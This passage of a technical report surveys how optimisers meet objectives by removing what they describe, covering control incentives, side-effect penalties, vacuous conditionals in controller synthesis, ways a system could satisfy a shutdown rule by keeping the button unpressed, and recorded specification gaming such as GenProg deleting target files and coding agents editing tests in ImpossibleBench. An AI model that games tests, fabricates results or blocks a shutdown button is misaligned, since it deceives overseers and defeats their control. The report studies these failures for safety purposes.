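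Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to ask whether an agent would use its decision to control something. The agent needs a motive, meaning that it could score higher if it were able to set that variable. It also needs the means, so its decision must affect the variable. When controlling the variable is a way for the agent to change its score, they call this an *instrumental control incentive*. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows for one exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the score. For the vase, one such chain is

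$$\text{robot's decision} \rightarrow \text{whether the vase is in the room} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

| Variable | Can the robot affect it? | Does it affect the score? | Possible control incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the vase is in the room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the owner takes the vase | Yes, by hiding it or persuading her | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the building has a chute | No | Yes | No |
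| Scratches on the floor | Yes | No | No |

The table classifies the scratches as a side effect because the robot doesn't use them to raise its score, even though it may scratch the floor on every trip.

The theorem covers any effect on the score, in either direction, so the chain through the vase is the same whether the robot throws vases away or guards them too fiercely. The diagram is also the same whether absence is worth 0.05 or 0.9. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives. It also requires the designer to know the causal relationships. A designer who forgot that the robot could talk to the owner would leave out an arrow and miss the incentive to persuade her.

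Giving the robot a reward that matches its expectations doesn't break the causal chain, because the score still depends on whether the vase is there. The effects cancel out only if the values are set correctly. The designer has to remove an arrow to rule out the incentive from the diagram alone.

Everitt and colleagues consider a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, and those opinions affect later clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate the user. They propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, as long as the model accurately predicts what the user would click with those original preferences.

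A designer could similarly use a separate model to score the vase robot on how likely its movements would be to deliver a vase safely, without checking for a vase at the end. The robot would have no reason to throw the vase away, but it would also have no reason to save it from the cleaner, so cutting the arrow has the same drawback as the payment.

*MONA* (2025) uses the theorem to compare two ways of training an agent that acts over many steps. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over everything after its action, up to the end of the task. A MONA agent has one only over the state and rewards immediately after its action. Suppose getting rid of the vase takes four steps, say lifting it, walking to the chute, opening the hatch and letting go. A high score for a missing vase at the end then gives a MONA agent no reason to take the early steps. It could still push a vase through an open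 hatch if the vase was already next to it.

### Penalising changes to the room

A designer can penalise the robot for making unnecessary changes instead of adjusting the absence value. Most such methods compare the room with a *baseline*, such as how the room would be if the robot had done nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that this baseline is used to measure the agent's impact, not to judge its performance. It therefore doesn't directly determine what a missing vase should score.

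Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

$$r - \beta \, d$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the current state is from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. They tested three baselines in small gridworlds.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, while the agent only has to reach a goal square. Under two of the three distance measures tested, agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change from the starting state.

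Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone. But in a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Several versions of the agent with this baseline took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break, since it would have broken if they had done nothing. An agent with no penalty achieved 0.98 of the best possible performance here, so the penalty caused the problem.

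The *stepwise* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, and the comparison includes that action's delayed effects. This baseline avoided both faults in these gridworlds. But Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight $\beta$ separately for each gridworld, using a measure of true performance that the agent couldn't see. A designer with a real robot may not have such a measure.

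The table below applies the three baselines to the robot in this report, with "There is no broken vase in the room" as the objective. The penalty is 1 if the robot can no longer return to the baseline state. The stepwise version applies this penalty for each irreversible action.

| What happens | No penalty | Starting state | Doing nothing throughout | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot carries the vase safely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
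| Robot breaks it and leaves the pieces | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Robot breaks it and removes the pieces | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −1.05 |
| Robot removes it intact | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Owner takes it intact | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three penalties stop the robot from throwing away an intact vase. With the starting state as the baseline, the robot loses a point when the owner takes the vase, so it has a reason to stop her. With the do-nothing baseline, it has no such reason, but it still gains 0.95 by removing the pieces, because it has already incurred the penalty for the break. With the stepwise baseline, it incurs another penalty for removing the pieces, which takes away that gain. This penalty would also discourage the robot from clearing up when the owner wanted it to.

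"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a driver on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so an agent at the wheel would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a robot's grip loosens when it stops acting, doing nothing while carrying the vase means dropping it.

The penalty also depends on how distance from the baseline is measured. The simplest measure tested gives the maximum penalty after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead averages how much harder it has become to reach each possible state, so the penalty grows with the damage. But in a gridworld with an off switch, versions of this measure that penalised only losses of reachability led the agent to disable the switch when the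 baseline was doing nothing throughout.

*RLVP* (2026) recommends penalising harmful actions but never omissions, and keeping a reward for the outcome as the main signal. When training used a penalty without an outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run, because the system learned to avoid the penalty by doing nothing useful. *RLVP* also pairs each penalty with a credit for the correct behaviour. Learning was slower and less stable without the credit.

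For the vase, that suggests penalising use of the chute instead of the vase's absence. If a missing vase scores 1 but using the chute carries an extra penalty of 0.95 or more, the robot gains nothing by using the chute or by stopping the owner. The weakness is in how the forbidden act is defined. Soares and colleagues warn that a penalty for deception gives a system a reason to search for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil in a toaster that burns the bread. After breaking the vase, the robot could still gain a full point by leaving the pieces where the cleaner will sweep them up. If the value of absence instead depends on the vase's condition just before it disappeared, broken pieces are worth 0 wherever they end up.

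## Objectives with a condition the system can make false

A designer who doesn't want to put a value on a missing vase may try to leave that case out of the objective, for example by writing "If the vase is on the table at noon, it must be on the shelf, unbroken, by one o'clock." The condition is meant to excuse the robot when there is no vase to move, but a robot that sends the vase down the chute at 11:55 also meets the objective. Leaving the case out has the same effect as giving a missing vase the full score of 1, so the robot again does better by using the chute than by carrying the vase.

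### True because the case never arises

Logicians write "if A then B" as $A \to B$. They usually treat it as a *material conditional*, which is false only when A is true and B is false.

| A: the vase is on the table at noon | B: it is on the shelf, unbroken, by one | $A \to B$ |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The "if" part is the *antecedent*. An outcome meets an objective *vacuously* when it does so only because the antecedent is false. People may mean something stronger by "if" in conversation, but software usually follows the truth table. For example, a program that checks the shelf only after finding a vase on the table will skip the check when the table is empty and report no failure.

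Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give the example of a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by working hard, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes of the match.

A condition is harmless if the system can't affect it. "If it rains, close the window" is a safe instruction for a household robot because the robot can't stop the rain.

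### Requests that never arrive

Many objectives for software concern requests that arrive over time. *Temporal logic* has signs for this. $\Box p$ ("always $p$") means that $p$ is true now and at every later moment, and $\Diamond p$ ("eventually $p$") means that $p$ is true now or at some later moment. Some papers write G and F instead. Let $r$ mean that somebody makes a request and $g$ that the system grants one. The rule that the system eventually grants every request is then

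$$\Box(r \to \Diamond g)$$

In words, whenever somebody makes a request, the system grants one at that moment or later.

In English, the designer might have said "grant the request", which presupposes that there is a request. The formula turns that presupposition into a condition, which a system may be able to make false. If a printer's software disconnects it from the network, nobody can send it a document, and the printer satisfies the formula for as long as it stays disconnected. The formula also doesn't record which request a grant answers, so a single grant can count as the answer to a hundred earlier requests.

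Requiring requests to keep coming doesn't necessarily help. Bloem and colleagues describe a system that must grant requests, assuming that its users keep making them forever ($\Box\Diamond r$) and that they wait for each grant before making another request. The system can satisfy this specification by never granting anything. After the first request, the users either wait forever, which breaks the first assumption, or ask again, which breaks the second.

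Some tools use a stricter reading of "if" that blocks this trick when the system has to grant each request at the next step. The system must then meet its step-by-step requirements for at least as long as the users meet theirs. A system that ignores the first request fails because it violates its requirements before the users have violated theirs. But if the system only has to grant requests *eventually*, the trick still works, because the system has not clearly violated its requirements at any particular step.

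A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, so a finite record can show that a system has broken it. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, or keeps happening. Bloem and colleagues point out that no finite record can show that a system has broken a liveness property, because the good thing could still happen later.

### Building a controller from assumptions

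These examples come from *reactive synthesis*, in which software builds a controller automatically from a written specification. The specification lists assumptions about the environment, which is everything the controller doesn't control, and guarantees that the controller has to fulfil. In the standard approach, the software looks for a controller that makes

$$\text{assumptions} \to \text{guarantees}$$

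true however the environment behaves. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment and the controller take turns to move.

Designers need assumptions because many jobs are impossible in a hostile environment. Brenguier's *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2018) gives the example of a program that sends messages over an unreliable network. If the network loses everything after a certain point, no program can deliver the rest, so the designer assumes that a message sent often enough will eventually get through. Roboticists still write specifications with such assumptions. In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024), a robot's task consists of environment assumptions that imply system guarantees.

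### The robot that parks in the corner

In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) show what can go wrong when software has to build a controller for one of two robots that share a maze of three columns and two rows.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | First robot's goal | | Second robot's goal |
| Lower row | Second robot's goal and starting place | | First robot's goal and starting place |

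Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can change rows only in the middle column. In each round, the second robot moves first and the first robot responds. Each can stay where it is or move one step into an empty cell.

The guarantee is that the first robot keeps visiting both of its goals forever. It couldn't do this if the second robot stayed in a middle cell permanently. The designer therefore assumes that the second robot also keeps visiting both of its own goals, which would require it to keep moving out of the middle.

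The designer intends the first robot to wait until the second has moved to the upper row, then enter the lower middle cell. Once the second robot reaches its upper right goal, the first should go up and across to the upper left. They should then return to the lower row in the same way and start again.

A synthesis tool called slugs produced a different controller:

1. If the second robot enters the lower middle cell, the first robot waits.
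2. When the second robot goes on to the upper row, the first robot moves to the lower left corner.
3. The first robot stays there forever.

The second robot can now never return to its lower left goal, so the assumption is false and the first robot no longer has to fulfil its guarantee. The first robot never reaches the upper left corner, but the controller is formally correct. If the second robot doesn't move at the start, the first robot enters the lower middle cell and stays there, trapping the second robot in its corner.

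The usual algorithm helps explain this. It ranks positions in the game, then builds a controller that moves towards better ranks. In another small example, Majumdar and colleagues show that the algorithm can give the same rank to two positions, one from which the controller can reach its own goal and one from which it can only keep the environment from fulfilling the assumption. Those ranks therefore don't direct the controller to the first position over the second.

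Majumdar and colleagues write that tools such as slugs regularly produce controllers like this. Their own evidence comes from one family of mazes, in which the usual algorithm produced controllers that blocked the second robot at all five sizes tested. These controllers were also much simpler. In a maze with 20 rows, the one that blocked the second robot had 64 internal states and took 21 seconds to compute, while one that let the second robot do its job had 5,799 states and took 201 seconds. They also ran three standard examples that come with slugs, but none has a liveness assumption, so those examples couldn't have revealed the problem.

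In a further test, Majumdar and colleagues let the second robot move two cells at a time and jump over the first. The specification had the same form, but the first robot's controller could no longer make the antecedent false by blocking the second robot. The usual algorithm then produced controllers that did the intended job.

### Keeping the assumption possible

Majumdar and colleagues' remedy is to add a requirement they call *non-conflictingness*. After every finite history, the environment must still be able to fulfil its liveness assumptions while the controller carries on as designed. Let $R$ be the set of all runs that can occur with the controller in place, $A$ the set of runs in which the environment fulfils its assumptions, and $\mathrm{pre}$ the set of all finite beginnings of a set of runs. The requirement is

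$$\mathrm{pre}(R) = \mathrm{pre}(R \cap A)$$

This means that whatever has happened so far, the run can still continue in a way that satisfies the assumptions. The parked robot fails this test because once it has settled in the lower left corner, the second robot can never return there. The exchange passes because the second robot can always go on to reach its next goal.

Majumdar and colleagues built an algorithm that finds controllers of this kind. It was about ten times slower than the usual algorithm in the original mazes, although both algorithms' worst-case running times grow at the same rate with the size of the problem.

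A more serious limit of the requirement is that the environment may be unable to use the opening the controller leaves. Suppose the second robot, on its way to the upper right, has to go back to the lower left to recharge its battery. In the intended exchange, the first robot is standing in the lower middle cell at that point, waiting for the second to reach the upper right. The second robot has a route to its goal, but its battery runs out before it gets there.

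### What one run cannot show

Majumdar and colleagues show that adding a clause about what happens in each run can't achieve the same effect. A property of single runs amounts to a list of acceptable runs, and a controller has the property if all its runs are on the list. Removing some of a controller's runs can therefore never make it lose such a property, but it can make it lose non-conflictingness. For example, runs in which the second robot waits are harmless as long as the controller also has runs that let the robot through. If those runs are removed, the second robot is blocked.

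In an invented example, two robots each have to open a door whenever a visitor rings the bell. The first leaves visitors free to ring, while the second would grab the hand of anyone who reached for the bell. If nobody comes all day, both just stand by the door, and the records of what they did are identical.

Majumdar and colleagues don't discuss rewards, but we can infer from this that a reward computed from a single run must give both robots the same score for that day. It therefore can't distinguish a robot that nobody asked from one that would have stopped anyone from asking. If a visitor comes and the second robot grabs their hand, the designer can penalise that, but only if the designer anticipated hand-grabbing and the record shows it. A tester can learn more by sending visitors to ring, and "How to tell whether a system passed because there was nothing to check" describes ways to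 measure this in trained systems.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a related result about rewards that depend only on the current state and action. They consider instructions such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start", which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. In any one environment, some reward of this kind ranks behaviours exactly as the instruction does. But no single reward does this in every environment, unless the instruction doesn't depend on what is possible. To write the reward for one environment, the designer has to know every state from which the agent can return to the start.

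That may help a designer who knows the building and wants to penalise irreversible acts, such as putting the vase through a grinder. It helps less with the parked robot, because Skalse and Abate's result is about what the environment makes possible, and that robot could step aside on its next turn. The second robot is stuck only because the parked one will keep choosing to stay, and a list of bad states wouldn't capture that.

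### What other repairs give up

Before Majumdar and colleagues' work, *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) proposed two conditions that Bloem and colleagues include in their survey.

A *best-effort* controller may make the assumptions impossible to fulfil after some history only if every other controller that satisfies the specification would also have to. An *assumption-preserving* controller never makes the assumptions impossible to fulfil when the environment could otherwise fulfil them without breaking the system's safety rules. Every assumption-preserving controller is also best-effort, but three controllers for the same small system show that a best-effort controller need not be assumption-preserving.

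| Controller | Best-effort? | Assumption-preserving? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the environment from the start, although it could have cooperated | No | No |
| Always cooperates | Yes | Yes |
| Sometimes cooperates, but sometimes enters a dead end and then blocks the environment | Yes | No |

In the dead end, the controller can no longer reach its own goals. It would break the specification if the environment kept fulfilling the assumptions, so any correct controller in that position has to prevent the environment from fulfilling them. A courier whose contract is "if customers send parcels, deliver them" is in a similar position once he throws away his van keys. He can then keep the contract only by stopping customers from sending parcels. Doing so meets the best-effort condition, which doesn't depend on why he threw away the keys.

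The assumption-preserving condition doesn't excuse him, but it can rule out controllers that a designer would want. Suppose the first robot in a maze can do its work only by permanently keeping the second robot out of the passage. A controller that does this fulfils the guarantee, and the best-effort condition accepts it if no correct controller could have let the second robot through. The assumption-preserving condition rejects it, which may leave the designer without a controller.

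D’Ippolito and colleagues also suggest checking the specification before building anything. The assumptions are *compatible* with the environment if the environment can fulfil them from every state, whatever the controller does. Every correct controller is then assumption-preserving. Brenguier calls such assumptions *ensurable*. *Discrete Event Controller Synthesis*, part of the documentation for the synthesis tool MTSA, gives a command for checking them. *LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) builds a similar idea into the problem by describing the environment as a set of strategies that enforce its specification no matter what the agent does.

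Bloem and colleagues call compatibility a rather strong condition. The original maze doesn't meet it, because the first robot can always park in the way. Neither does the factory that D'Ippolito and colleagues use as their main example, where a robot arm moves products between an oven, a drill and a press, on the assumption that raw products keep arriving. To keep their model finite, they made each finished product return as a raw one. An arm that does "absolutely nothing" satisfies the specification, because without finished products the supply of raw ones runs out and the assumption becomes false.

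They propose a different assumption, that whenever the arm puts a product in the out tray, the product eventually reappears in the in tray. This assumption is itself a conditional, so an idle arm makes it vacuously true. Here that helps the designer, because the assumption still holds and the arm must therefore still produce something.

These conditions all concern a controller that makes an assumption false, and none determines what it should do if the assumption fails for another reason. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If one plane too many arrives, the system may stop serving every plane without violating its specification. They would prefer it to respond a little more slowly, or to ignore only the extra plane. They compared eleven approaches to synthesis and found no single approach that is correct,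 copes well with failed assumptions, keeps trying when success isn't certain, and helps the environment fulfil its assumptions.

### "If the button is pressed, shut down"

An instruction to shut down an AI system has the same form as the rule about requests. Let $p$ mean that somebody presses the button and $s$ that the system shuts down. The instruction is then

$$\Box(p \to \Diamond s)$$

Because the formula uses "eventually", a system that has ignored a button press for a year hasn't yet broken the rule, so a designer should replace $\Diamond s$ with a deadline. Even with a deadline, a system can satisfy the rule by locking the button in a safe, which keeps the antecedent false because nobody can press the button.

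A rule that the system shut down if the button is pressed doesn't limit how the button comes to be pressed or left unpressed, so Soares and colleagues must separately require that the system neither prevent nor cause the press.

A designer might try to get the same result by scoring the four possible outcomes differently. Bloem and colleagues give scores for the standard approach, for an approach that gives extra credit whenever the system fulfils its guarantee, and for a cooperative approach that also values the assumption. They intend the numbers only to show which outcomes are better than others. Here are the same scores applied to the button:

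| Outcome | Standard | Extra credit for the guarantee | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed, and the system shuts down | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Pressed, but the system keeps running | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Not pressed, but the system shuts down anyway | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Not pressed, and the system keeps running | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The standard scores don't distinguish between a button that nobody wanted to press and one that nobody could reach. With either of the other two, the system does better by shutting down than by working normally, and under the cooperative scores it does best if it also gets somebody to press the button. Those scores suit a printer, whose owner wants it to receive documents and print them. The owner of an AI system wants it to keep running on most days, without a press. ("Choosing what absence is worth" covers utility indifference, which tries to balance the motives to cause and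 prevent a press.)

Non-conflictingness would at least rule out locking the button in the safe, because it must always remain possible for somebody to press it. But a person with a working button may be no better off than the second robot with its flat battery. If the system moves the button to the roof, or talks everyone out of pressing it, it still meets the condition, because somebody could still press the button.

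## What evolved programs and trained models have done

The maze controller came from software that worked through a written specification. Other optimisers, which try things out and keep whatever scores well, have also met objectives by removing what those objectives described. This happened in ordinary engineering work, long before anyone trained a language model to write code.

### An empty list and some missing files

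The program GenProg repairs faulty programs by imitating evolution. It makes altered copies of a faulty program, runs each on a set of tests, and makes more new copies from those that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them, and GenProg appears in several.

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers that could be out of order.

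A program that checks whether a list of $n$ numbers is in order usually compares neighbours:

$$x_i \le x_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n-1$$

A sorting test that only compares neighbouring numbers passes an empty list, because there are no neighbours to compare. Python's `all` returns `True` for an empty list for the same reason. A program that always returned the single number 7 would also pass. A full test of sorting also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

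In other experiments, the researchers kept the ideal outputs in text files and scored each program by how closely its output matched them. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, although they were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted all the target files when it ran. With no target output left to compare against, the test function gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

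Only one program removed anything here, and the others benefited from it. The removal gave that program no advantage, because evolution favours programs that score better than their rivals, and its rivals also had perfect scores. So a search can produce a removal that selection doesn't particularly favour, and a single removal can spoil the scores of everything that shares the evaluator.

In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One evolved player won many games by immediately requesting a move very far away. Its opponents enlarged their own copies of the board to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed. A crashed program could not make its next move, so under the rules it forfeited the match.

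Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making the organisms copy faster, so his system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and eliminated any that copied faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they met them, but they kept copying outside the test, at ever higher rates.

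When Ofria varied the test inputs, the organisms began to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main population and eliminating any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The collection contains the best stories from 90 submissions, so it is good evidence that searches can find such tricks, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

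### Repairing a program by deleting what it does

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined patches that GenProg and two similar automatic program repair systems produced for real software. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave the correct output for every test input. They then counted the plausible patches that amounted to a single deletion, meaning that the patch removed a line or block of code, or made the program return or exit before reaching it.

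| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Plausible and equivalent to one deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

Across the three systems, 163 of the 181 plausible patches (90%) were equivalent to deleting something. The 181 exclude most of the patches the systems reported, because those failed the tests that should have screened them out.

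The usual explanation is that one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used. If the feature no longer does anything, it can't produce the wrong output, so the test passes. In libtiff, which handles image files, a safety check sometimes fired when it shouldn't. The tests included such a case but none in which the check had to fire. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole that let a remote attacker run their own code.

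Many of the implausible patches got through because the evaluator counted a crash as a pass. To test patches for the programming language PHP, GenProg used the patched version of PHP to run the test script. It accepted a patch if one part of the script's exit code was 0, and that part was also 0 if the script crashed. A patch could therefore pass by breaking PHP badly enough to crash the script. Only 29 of GenProg's 196 PHP patches were plausible.

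Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can do little except remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of 105 defects and correct patches for 3, the same totals as AE. GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. Kali's correct patches show that deletion is sometimes the right repair, just as it is right to delete a test for a feature the company has dropped.

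Better tests did not make GenProg produce correct patches. Qi and colleagues fixed the evaluator, added tests that exposed each bad patch and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added tests against those as well, it produced none. Lehman and colleagues, however, report that closing the loopholes in their GenProg examples eventually led to working repairs. The difference may be whether the search can reach a correct repair once removal no longer passes the tests. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have made only 3 of those patches.

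### Specifications that require nothing

A system that also writes the specification it must satisfy has an easier option, which is to write one that excludes nothing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Negative Tests as Completeness Signal for Formal Specification Synthesis*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to prevent this when they trained language models to write specifications for existing programs.

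They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A `requires` clause states what must be true of a program's input, and an `ensures` clause states what will then be true of its output. The verifier checks that the program never breaks the conditional

$$\text{requires} \to \text{ensures}$$

A model can make any program meet its specification by writing `ensures true`, which every output satisfies, or `requires false`, which no input satisfies.

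The training method, SpecRL, gives up to 1 point for each attempt:

$$r = 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.50 \times \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{\text{wrong outputs tried}}$$

The model earns one part of the reward if its answer is readable, a second if it compiles and a third if the verifier accepts it, and it must pass each stage to reach the next. For the last part, an automated test tries the specification on outputs that the original program never produces. For example, if the original program finds the largest number in a list, the specification should reject 100 as the answer for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5.

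By this formula, `requires false` would earn 0.5, because it compiles and passes the verifier but rejects nothing. A genuine specification that the verifier can't prove earns only 0.2. Fewer than 2% of attempts by the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues started from passed the verifier, so the formula would have strongly favored `requires false`.

SpecRL samples eight attempts at a time and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose seven honest attempts compile but fail verification, and the eighth is `requires false`. The average reward would be 0.2375, and the empty specification would score 2.65 standard deviations above it. Huang and colleagues prevent this by giving specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false` a reward of 0. The empty specification then scores 2.65 standard deviations below the group's average, so training discourages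 it as strongly as it would have encouraged it.

Huang and colleagues write that without this rule the model "quickly collapses to these degenerate outputs". They give no figure for the collapse. Their ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time, took out other parts of the reward:

| Reward used to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Attempts that passed the verifier | Wrong outputs rejected |
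|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| No points for rejecting wrong outputs | 4.15% | 19.11% |
| No points for passing the verifier | 1.56% | 29.42% |

The points for rejecting wrong outputs do make specifications stronger, but the effect is modest when the zero-reward rule is already in place.

A model can also exclude only the awkward inputs. One specification for the largest-number program requires the list not to be empty, even though the program returns −1 for an empty list. The specification would therefore accept 99 as the answer in that case. It contains neither `true` nor `false`, and the zero-reward rule lets it through, but the model loses points for the wrong outputs the specification fails to reject.

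### Proofs and answers with little in them

A mathematical theorem can have the same fault as `requires false`. "If $n$ is a whole number that is both even and odd, then $n = 7$" has a valid proof, which a proof checker would accept, because no number meets the conditions. If a system earns reward for each theorem it proves and also writes the theorems, it can gain reward by writing hypotheses that contradict each other. If someone else wrote the contradictory hypotheses by mistake, a system that detects the contradiction earns reward in the same way, although it has removed nothing.

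Rewards for factual accuracy raise a similar problem when they count only the claims an answer makes. Suppose a user asks for a short biography, and a model can make ten claims, eight of them true.

| Answer | Share of claims that are true | Number of false claims | True claims minus false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 0.8 | 2 | 6 |
| The eight true claims | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| One true claim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
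| No claims | 0/0 | 0 | 0 |

The user wants the two false claims removed and the other eight kept. Scoring by the share of true claims gives a full, accurate biography the same score as a single safe sentence. It also discourages additions, because if every claim so far is true, adding one that the model is less than certain of lowers the expected share. With the total in the last column, a claim that is true with probability $p$ changes the expected score by $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, so the model gains by including any claim that is more likely true than false.

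These examples show which answers a reward would favour. Whether a particular model learns to give them depends on its training.

### Agents that profit from something missing

Some evaluators reward an agent for the absence of something even when the agent did nothing to cause that absence. The benchmark τ-bench tests AI customer service agents that must follow a company's rules. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, find that it is non-refundable and refuse the request. The scoring program compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one, and for some tasks also checks the agent's replies for certain words.

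In some tasks, the agent should refuse the request, and the evaluator passes the agent if the database is unchanged. An agent that never looks anything up also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

The idle agent's 38% score on the airline tasks affects how we should read other agents' results. Suppose an agent scores 50% and passes every task that the idle agent passes. It has then passed only 12 of the remaining 62 percentage points, or about 19% of the tasks that required action. If a developer used the same scoring rule as a training reward, an agent would receive 0.38 on average for doing nothing.

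*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a test in which a model has to work through several tasks, each described in its own file, and save the answers. One file should contain an article to summarise but is empty. The scoring program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the file empty, read the scoring program and made up a summary of the missing article.

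The experimenters had emptied "the article" before the model started, so the model only exploited an evaluator that didn't check whether the article was empty. The model supplied a stand-in, much as a blank vase record can earn a full score when the vase is missing.

Another of their eight settings tests for selective removal. A model answers customers' questions and must end each conversation by sharing a link for rating it. If the model leaves out the link more often with belligerent customers than with friendly ones, fewer low ratings reach its record and its average rises, as the clinic's did when it transferred its sickest patients. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measure the difference between the two rates of omission and count negative differences as 0. Chance variation can then only push the measured rate up, so a small positive rate is weak evidence of selective omission. Average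 exploitation rates were highest in other settings, including one in which models could reach a sales quota by recording invalid sales.

### Coding agents and the tests they have to pass

Coding agents are language models that can read files, edit them and run programs. When a programmer asks one to make the tests pass, the agent often has permission to edit the tests too. *TDFlow* (2025), which describes a system of agents for writing code against tests, lists ways in which an agent can cheat. Several of them empty a description:

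| What the agent does | Description that becomes empty |
|---|---|
| Marks the failing test as one to skip | "the test that fails in this run" |
| Changes the settings so that fewer tests run | "the failing tests in this run" |
| Changes the test's input data so that the failing case doesn't occur | "the case in which the program fails" |

An agent can also keep the test but change what it checks, so the objective for the failing test in "Which object is meant, and at what moment" required the test's text to stay the same.

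*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents exploit tests. It takes coding tasks from two established benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description. In the *one-off* version, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the *conflicting* version, two tests expect different answers to the same question. The agents had instructions to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A solution that follows the description cannot pass, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

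On the 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real repairs to large programs, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated in 50% of the conflicting versions and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in 49%. The rate was much lower on short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 cheated in 2.9% of the one-off versions.

Another model sorted the successful attempts on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks by method. When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated, they did so by modifying the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. One of GPT-5's solutions made an error code count as equal to any text that a test compared it with, so two contradictory tests could both pass. This solution defeated the tests without removing anything, much like putting the cloth over the camera.

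Zhong and colleagues use "modified the tests" to cover both deleting and editing a test, and they don't count deletions separately. In the example they print, Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept the test but reversed its condition, so that it required two things to be the same instead of different. They also cite a single developer's complaint that an assistant had deleted a whole test file. Their figures therefore show that agents often tamper with tests they can't honestly pass, but don't measure how often agents do this by removing a test.

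The rate is much lower in everyday work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 changes that coding agents made to fix performance problems. Of these, 472 changed at least one test file, and only 3 of those removed tests. But the agents in the two studies had different incentives. A slow program may already pass its tests, in which case deleting them achieves nothing, whereas the agents in the impossible tasks had no other way to pass.

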